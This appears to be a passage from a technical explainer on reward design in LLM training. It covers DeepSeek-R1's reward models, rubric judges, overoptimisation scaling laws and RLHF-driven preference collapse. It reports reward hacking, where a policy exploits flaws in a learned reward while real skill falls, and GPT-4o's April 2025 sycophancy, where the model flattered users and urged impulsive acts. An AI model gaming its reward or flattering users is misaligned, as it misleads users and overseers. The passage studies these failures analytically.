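The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning problems. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs, comparing each one four times with the responses in shuffled order because AI judges tend to favour a response for its position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to reward length. The reward model has R1's architecture except for the output layer. During GRPO it scored only the final summary, so the reward didn't depend on how helpful the reasoning looked.

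The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored each response individually, including its reasoning. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the matching model supplied the reward for its responses.

The second GRPO stage lasted 1,700 steps and used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. There are no scores from step 1,300, just before these were added, so the table doesn't show their effect separately from that of the reasoning rewards in the same stage.

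The jump on Arena-Hard is also weak evidence of a gain in human preference, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, and an AI judge scores the benchmark. R1's training therefore partly rewarded answers preferred by a judge much like the one that later graded it. Votes from people are better evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. But that ranking didn't include earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't show how much the 400 steps contributed.

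### Why only 400 steps

Guo and colleagues kept the preference stage short because they found that longer training on the learned reward could lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* is one plot from a run with the helpfulness model, in which the reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can lose coding skill just by practising something else. Mathematical skill fell this way in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs. The plot also doesn't measure whether people liked the responses less, which is what the term usually means.

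DeepSeek's caution still makes sense given its other settings. InstructGPT relied on a frozen reference model to limit the damage from a faulty reward, whereas R1 used a tiny β, and if the second stage kept the 400-step schedule, its reference model changed again at step 1,600, in the middle of the preference training. That left stopping early as the main safeguard. Guo and colleagues write that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, and that they relied on supervised data and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning for those tasks.

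### What each kind of reward leaves out

An answer check gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. It also works only for questions whose answers can be verified, and DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1's training because it couldn't easily verify them. When the check runs a program against tests, a wrong program can pass if the tests are too weak. For 7,655 competition problems without public test cases, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated them. It used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, then kept the tests that caught incorrect submissions.

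A preference model can score tone, clarity and usefulness, but it rewards whatever its judges tend to favour, even when it doesn't make an answer better. Balancing answer lengths removes one bias but leaves others, such as a preference for confident wording or neat formatting. A commentator in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* says that reading preferences are subjective and so suit this kind of training less well than mathematics or code.

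Safety labels have gaps too. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 without DeepSeek's external filter scored 58.0 with its reasoning hidden and 35.0 with it visible, compared with 67.0 for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the weak result to requests involving intellectual property, such as song lyrics. If the labelling guidelines didn't treat those requests as unsafe, the reward model would not have penalised R1 for fulfilling them.

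PPO and GRPO can each use either kind of reward, and developers have tried all four combinations:

| | Learned reward model | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | InstructGPT | VC-PPO, VAPO |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |

DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, but nearly as well when it was 1. This fits the account of PPO's collapse on long reasoning, and it means that a badly tuned PPO run provides little evidence about the reward.

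### One stage with several rewards

By December 2025, DeepSeek had replaced its separate reasoning and preference stages with a single GRPO stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes mixing reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in this stage so that the model doesn't forget one while learning another. Reasoning and agent tasks get a rule-based reward for the outcome, a penalty for length and the language reward. For general requests, a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment, scores the responses using a separate rubric for each prompt.

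When rewards are mixed, their scales matter in V3.2 because it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group get the top score and half the bottom. An answer check worth 0 or 1 would give advantages of ±0.5, while a rubric worth 0 to 10 would give ±5, so general requests would dominate the update. R1's version of GRPO did divide by the standard deviation, so it gave ±1 in both cases.

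A reward can directly set a model's behaviour, as the length penalty shows. DeepSeek trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data and with a weaker penalty, so that it could produce longer reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4*, the paper on V3.2's successor, reports separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and context window.

### Rubrics and human judgement

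A rubric splits a vague question about quality into yes-or-no criteria. For a walking tour for elderly visitors, it might ask whether the plan includes rest breaks and whether the routes are accessible. The reward is a weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k g_k(x, y)

where g_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if not. This looks like a verifier, but a language model usually decides whether each criterion is met, and often writes the criteria as well.

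*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics make AI judges agree more often with people, using 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Written by the model from the prompt alone | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Written by the model with sample responses to look at | 64.7% | 65.9% |
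| Refined | 73.7% | 70.9% |

The judges did worse with a simple rubric than with none. The refined version starts from eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, since such a criterion is too broad to tell the responses apart. It also drops duplicate criteria and those that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that criteria measuring nearly the same thing don't count it several times.

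*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 1,147 response pairs with human labels. Many of the rejected responses are much longer, better formatted or more confident than the preferred ones. Ordinary reward models and AI judges mostly scored at or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because they followed those surface cues. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58 per cent, and expert-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points. The pairs are deliberately misleading, so these figures don't estimate how often judges err on ordinary requests.

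The experts wrote their rubrics without seeing any responses, and Shen and colleagues' models did worst under that same condition, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The models checked explicit instructions well but missed requirements that people leave unstated, such as the rest breaks.

It is less clear that better rubrics produce models that people prefer. Shen and colleagues trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on 4,000 real user prompts, and the models trained with their refined rubrics scored best on two benchmarks. Both benchmarks also use rubrics for scoring, though physicians wrote the criteria for one of them. The reward rose by up to 160 per cent during training, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubric methods, but reward hacking would also raise the reward. The study did not have people compare the models' responses.

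Developers can also train the rubric writer on human choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this with GRPO. The policy writes a rubric for a research question, and its main reward depends on whether that rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The finished rubrics then supply the reward for a second policy, which writes the reports.

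## GPT-4o in April 2025: rewards that depart from what people prefer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by that Sunday, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, as a pursuit of human approval in which a model may exploit its evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

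### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data.

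Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward for correcting it is 0.30 higher than the reward for agreeing. Three changes to the reward each shift this difference by 0.12 in favour of agreeing. If the reference model corrects and agrees equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal KL-regularised policy corrects the user 95 per cent of the time before the changes, 86 per cent after one, 65 per cent after two and 35 per cent after all three.

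OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so it shared a bias with the new reward signal and was poorly suited to revealing it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

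The cause is less certain than the sequence of events, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish training runs that each left out one change, the weights of the reward signals, or an estimate of how much the clicks contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally. Neither account names the algorithm. OpenAI's description fits PPO, GRPO and several other methods, because it says only that the model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The episode is therefore evidence about rewards and gives no reason to prefer one of these algorithms to another.

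### Training against a stand-in for people

Measuring when a rising reward stops matching people's preferences takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgements with those of a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its preferences as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

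They optimised in two ways. PPO trained a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters. Best-of-n left the policy unchanged, sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Both ways, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

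PPO: d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. By these formulas, the whole gain has disappeared at 4 times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-n and at about 7.4 times with PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

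Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The gold score then rises half as fast as the proxy score, but never drops. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

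Gao and colleagues' findings on the KL penalty don't fit easily with the usual account of the reference model. They used no penalty in most of their PPO runs. When they varied its coefficient, β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A larger β kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the run early would have done. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. PPO's limit on movement away from the old policy also slowed the drift from the starting model, and the team couldn't explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They warn that these results may depend on their settings. If the results hold more widely, a reference model limits how far a policy follows a faulty reward but doesn't guide it towards better responses on the way.

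### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with other losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

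Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With the weaker constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and at the largest size it declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. GPT-4 judged the outputs, so the curves show a departure from its preferences and only indirectly from people's.

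Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to stop training when the win rate peaks therefore has to generate responses and judge them, which is part of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

The cause also differs from PPO's. DPO collects no scores for new responses, but its loss can let probability move to responses outside the dataset, as explained earlier. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training a small recurrent network on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

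### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√ min( K, log M )

where K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference model and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further can't raise the maximum and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes progress slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the useful KL budget doubles and the largest gain grows by about 41 per cent. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts.)

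To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raised M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M reached 99.0 per cent, too close to tell the two logarithmic rules apart, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern still held, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses and did not train a policy, so the budget is a rough guide for a PPO or GRPO run.

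### When the labels themselves favour agreement

Unlike a gold model's labels, which are correct by definition, a user's thumbs-up can be wrong because people may click on what pleases them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a bias in the ratings makes the policy more sycophantic.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible response either agrees with it or corrects it. The KL-regularised optimal policy agrees more often than the reference model exactly when the average of exp(r/β), weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones.

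Whether a reward model reduces or increases sycophancy can depend on the strength of the penalty, β, because the exponential in the optimal policy gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time, and every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0, but the tenth is charming and earns 2, so agreeing responses average 0.2. With β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 38 per cent of the time, less than the reference model's 50 per cent. With β = 0.5 it agrees 46 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.25, 85 per cent.

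When β is large, only the average rewards matter, and Shapira and colleagues trace these to the raters. Across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, the reward favours agreement if the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response are positive. It isn't enough for most raters to prefer agreement on most pairs. If raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 1 per cent of the time on the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.1 and the reward favours correction.

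They then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's wrong belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average score. On those prompts, best-of-n made a model more sycophantic as n grew, while on the others it made the model less so. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version.

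A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that confirms it, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They haven't tested this. The conjecture is relevant to GPT-4o because users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly ranked responses to other people's prompts.

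### When 60 per cent prefer one answer

Raters may also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60 per cent prefer answer X, 40 per cent prefer Y, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 = 0.405. At the KL-regularised optimum, the odds of X against Y are the reference model's odds, here 1, times

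exp(0.405 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 and the policy gives X 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.5 the share is 69 per cent. With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 and the share is 98 per cent, so the response that 40 per cent of raters prefer appears only 2 per cent of the time. The reward model captures the raters' split exactly, but the objective turns a small lead into near certainty when β is low.

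Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this. They point out that the policy matches the raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives X a probability of 0.2, the optimal policy for β = 1 gives X 27 per cent of the time, although most raters prefer it. Reference models rarely give two answers equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because the probability of a response shrinks with every extra token.

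DPO has the same optimum. For a pair that raters split 60 to 40, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.405, so X's odds again change by a factor of exp(0.405/β). This holds under the earlier assumptions about the raters, the data and the network. The pair also needs more than one label, or the data cannot reflect the split.

### How GRPO combines the same preferences

The original form of GRPO leads to a different policy, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show. They leave out clipping and treat each answer as a single action. GRPO's average coefficient for an answer is then its average advantage A plus β(π_ref/π − 1). Training stops changing the policy when this sum is the same for every answer. Both parts average to zero over the policy's own responses, so the common value has to be zero, and

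π = π_ref / (1 − A/β)

This replaces the exponential in the KL-regularised optimum because GRPO's KL term follows the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and standardising the advantage removes the reward's scale.

In a group of two, the better-scored answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Let γ be the chance that X outscores Y minus the chance that Y outscores X. If the policy gives X with probability p, a sample of X meets a Y with probability 1 − p, so X's average advantage is γ(1 − p). Solving for p gives

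p = ½ [ 1 − β/γ + √( (1 − β/γ)² + 4 (β/γ) π_ref(X) ) ]

γ depends on the scorer. If a randomly chosen rater judges each comparison, γ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A fixed reward model that has learned the gap of 0.405 ranks X first every time, so γ is 1.

| Share of X in the final policy | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised optimum (PPO and DPO) | 98% | 60% |
| GRPO, groups of two, random rater for each comparison | 81% | 55% |
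| GRPO, groups of two, fixed reward model | 95% | 71% |
| GRPO, very large groups, fixed reward model | 99.8% | 85% |

The rows with a fixed reward model would be the same whether the majority was 51 or 99 per cent, because standardising two different rewards keeps only their order. This matters most for narrow majorities. Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer X, the reference model gives X a probability of 0.01, and β is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath. The KL-regularised optimum produces X 2.7 per cent of the time, while GRPO with groups of two produces it 96 per cent of the time. Training might take a long time to reach that level, since at first only about one group in fifty contains both answers.

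Vojnovic and Yun also show how to recover the usual optimum by multiplying the KL penalty by the importance ratio and no longer dividing by the standard deviation, two changes later made in DeepSeek-V3.2. In large groups, these changes return GRPO almost exactly to the optimum that gives X 98 per cent at β = 0.1. They correct GRPO's departure from RLHF, but the minority's preference is still lost.

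### Remedies and their limits

OpenAI planned fixes to both testing and training. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned an early test phase with volunteer users. They may like flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did, so this phase will help only if OpenAI asks them for more than their approval. In training, it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions, although long-term satisfaction is harder and slower to measure.

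Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels during the run, as DeepSeekMath did. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for PPO. If the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, splitting the run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b d log k. Taken literally, twice as many rounds would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start, but they accept that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. New labels from the same raters would also repeat any preference for agreement.

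For that bias, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at the reference model's level is

λ = β log( average of exp(r/β) when agreeing / average of exp(r/β) when correcting )

or zero if this is negative. In the example with β = 0.25, a penalty of 0.43 brings agreement back from 85 to 50 per cent. Among all policies that meet this limit, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise have produced. The formula does nothing about sycophancy already present in the reference model. It also needs a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality and knows which beliefs are false, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors as it would a reward model's. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, although they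 cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

To handle honest disagreement between people, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the policy's own log-probability, so that training maximises the average of r − log π_θ. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60 to 40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities. But without a reference model, every possible string of tokens starts with equal weight, and most strings are nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained this way wrote unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty (natural text has low perplexity). Their working version applies the new term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. It brought the policy's preferences 29 per cent closer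 to the reward model's for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent closer for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure agreement with a reward model, so they reflect agreement with people only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

It isn't always desirable either for a policy to match the raters by giving each answer as often as they prefer it. If 40 per cent of raters prefer a comforting falsehood, a matched policy tells it 40 per cent of the time. Even on a question of taste, matching pleases fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 60 per cent of users prefer X and the rest prefer Y, a policy that always answers X pleases 60 per cent of them, while one that answers X 60 per cent of the time and Y otherwise pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. However, matching sometimes gives users with the minority preference the answer they want, and it shows someone who asks for many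 answers the real range of opinion.

Personalisation could in principle satisfy everyone by giving each user the kind of response they prefer. OpenAI proposed more of it after the rollback, including a choice of default personalities, because no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. This works for differences in taste, but it could make sycophancy worse, because a model that adapts to each user's approval will give the most flattery to the users who enjoy it most.
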